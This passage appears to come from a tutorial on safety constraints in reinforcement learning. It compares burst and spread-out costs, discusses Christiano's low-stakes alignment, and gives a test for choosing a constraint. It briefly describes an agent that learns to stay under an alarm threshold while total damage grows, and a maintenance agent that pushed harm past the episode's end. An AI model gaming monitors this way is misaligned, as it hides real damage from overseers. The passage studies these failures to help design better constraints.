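So far, each step's harm has depended only on that step's cost, but some costs continue to do harm in later steps. Suppose each unit of cost in the ten-step example does one unit of harm in the step where it occurs and one in every later step. Spreading the cost evenly then does $10+9+\dots+1=55$ units of harm. Putting it all in the first step does 100, and putting it all in the last does 10.

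*Time-Cumulative Toxicity of Neonicotinoids* describes poisons whose effects build up similarly. For certain carcinogens, the effect of a steady exposure grew with $C\times t^2$ or a higher power of time. Under $C\times t^2$, doubling the duration and halving the concentration doubles the effect. For steady exposures, this is equivalent to an exponent of $p=1/2$ on concentration, but that formula doesn't distinguish an early burst from a late one.

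A late burst can also appear better because the count of harm stops too soon. If the damage lasts beyond the tenth step, the burst moves harm outside the episode, as happened when the bridge-maintenance agent neglected repairs near year 20. Leiby and Rubin avoid this in their model by adding a charge for the pollution that remains when the scheme ends.

Spreading a cost out does less harm than a burst when damage heals between steps. Suppose a motor takes ten units of cost, each adding one unit of damage, and half of the existing damage heals before each new step. The damage stays below 2 if the motor takes one unit per step, but reaches 10 if it takes all ten at once. If the motor fails permanently at a damage level of 5, only the burst destroys it. Without healing, the damage would pass 5 either way, and spreading the cost would only delay the failure.

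If a step does harm only when its cost exceeds a threshold, either the burst or the even spread can do more harm, depending on the threshold. Suppose each step above the threshold does one unit of harm. With a threshold of 5, the full burst does one unit and spreading the cost evenly does none. With a threshold of 0.5, the burst still does one unit, but spreading the cost evenly does ten. If the harm is irreversible and can happen only once, such as the death of a patient, the even spread causes it in the first step under the lower threshold, and the remaining nine steps add nothing.

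### Incidents, inspections and repairs

Each separate violation may also have a fixed cost, however small the violation is. A factory might have to stop production for an inspection, for example. If each of $k$ equal violations does fixed harm $F$ plus $\mu$ times its squared cost, a total cost of $C$ does harm

$$kF+\frac{\mu C^2}{k}.$$

If we treat $k$ as continuous, the total harm is lowest at $k=C\sqrt{\mu/F}$. With $C=10$, $\mu=0.1$ and $F=0.4$, five violations cause 4 units of harm, ten cause 5, and a single burst causes 10.4. A rule that required completely even spending would therefore cause more harm than one that allowed a few moderate incidents.

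Limited repair capacity makes bursts worse. Suppose a crew can repair 2 units of damage per step. If an agent causes 1 unit per step, the crew keeps up. If it causes 10 at once, 8 units remain after the first step's repairs, then 6, 4 and 2. That adds up to 20 unit-steps of unrepaired damage, although each unit of damage is no worse than when the damage is spread out. Bursts can also disable the repair mechanism. For example, narcosis can prevent a worker from leaving a room full of gas.

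However, a burst may be easier to detect than the same cost spread out. An alarm that responds only to costs above 2 would catch a burst of 10 and miss ten violations of 1. If operators respond to the alarm by fixing the cause, the burst may prevent more harm later than it causes. An agent that learned to stay below the alarm threshold would look safer under a per-step limit while the total damage grew.

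### When no small set of decisions matters

The designer can safely ignore bursts when the stakes are low. In *Low stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. Only average behaviour matters, over periods much longer than the time it takes to collect new data and retrain the system.

The definition limits both the size of the harm and the time before a correction. Let $\rho$ be the most that one decision can change expected value, assuming the system behaves well afterwards. Let $L$ be the number of decisions between collecting data and being able to use a system trained on it. The aim over $T$ decisions is for the total loss, compared with a well-behaved system, to be at most of order

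$$\rho L\sqrt T .$$

The average loss per decision then shrinks like $\rho L/\sqrt T$. With a delay of $L = 10$ decisions, it is about $0.01\rho$ after a million decisions, ignoring constants. The bound is useful only if $\rho L$, the damage possible before retraining takes effect, is small compared with everything at stake.

Christiano measures the loss from each decision by all its later consequences. The total loss is then exactly the sum of the losses from individual decisions, even if harm isn't additive in the earlier sense. If a tenth violation in a row would cause a disaster, that decision has a large loss, so $\rho$ must be large too. Instead of asking whether violations do more harm together, we can therefore ask whether any decision could have a very large loss in a situation the system might reach.

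The bound on the total loss follows from standard results on online learning when the losses are convex. The losses of neural networks are not convex, and Christiano gives only informal reasons to expect similar behaviour from them. He also assumes that AI systems cannot quickly corrupt their training or seize resources from people. If they can, retraining might come too late or not work.

A video recommender that makes a few dull suggestions may meet the low-stakes condition, but the sprint van does not, because one minute at 60 km/h over the limit could kill someone, and retraining the driving policy the next day would not undo the death.

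Christiano assumes low stakes in order to separate the problem of choosing a good training objective from the problem of avoiding catastrophes, without claiming that the world is low-stakes. He also points out that low stakes do not guarantee safety. If people can't understand what a system is doing, conditions can deteriorate through thousands of small changes, none of which matters much alone. Limits on bursts would not prevent this, and a limit on average cost would help only if the cost function measured the deterioration.

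### A test for choosing the constraint

A designer can often estimate how much harm $k$ violations do when they occur together and when they occur far apart, perhaps from a simulator, a controlled test or records of past incidents. "Together" should cover both one large violation in a single step and several ordinary violations in consecutive steps, because the harm can differ between them.

For the first case, let $R$ be the harm of one violation $k$ times the ordinary size, divided by the harm of $k$ ordinary violations far apart. If harm follows a power law, then $R=k^{p-1}$, so

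$$p=1+\frac{\log R}{\log k}.$$

If one violation does 30 times as much harm as ten violations a tenth its size, $p$ is about 2.5. The designer should repeat the comparison with other values of $k$. If the estimates of $p$ differ widely, as they do for chlorine at different durations, no single power describes the harm.

| Result of the comparison | Suitable constraint |
|---|---|
| About equal harm together and apart | Budget on total cost |
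| More harm in one step, rising smoothly | Convex penalty on each step's cost |
| Severe or irreversible harm above a known size | Per-step limit below that size |
| More harm in consecutive steps | Limit on a sliding window, or on a running total that fades as damage heals |
| Less harm together | Limit on the number of incidents, with a cap if large ones are dangerous |

A designer can combine these constraints, as is done in workplaces. If the harm also depends on how violations are distributed across episodes, the designer can compare one high-cost episode with the same total cost spread over many episodes. If the single episode does more harm, the designer also needs a CVaR constraint or a hard budget.

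In a robot motor that overheats, a burst might be one second at ten times the usual excess current, or ten consecutive seconds at the usual excess. If ten consecutive seconds burn out the motor but ten separate seconds do not, squaring the current at each step won't distinguish them, because the sum of squares is the same, but a limit on accumulated heat will.

Even when no one can estimate the harm precisely, the designer can calculate how much reward a cap would sacrifice. In the ten-step example, a cap of 2 reduces the best reward from 11.0 to 10.2. The cap is worth adding if the extra harm from the burst would be equivalent to more than 0.8 units of reward.
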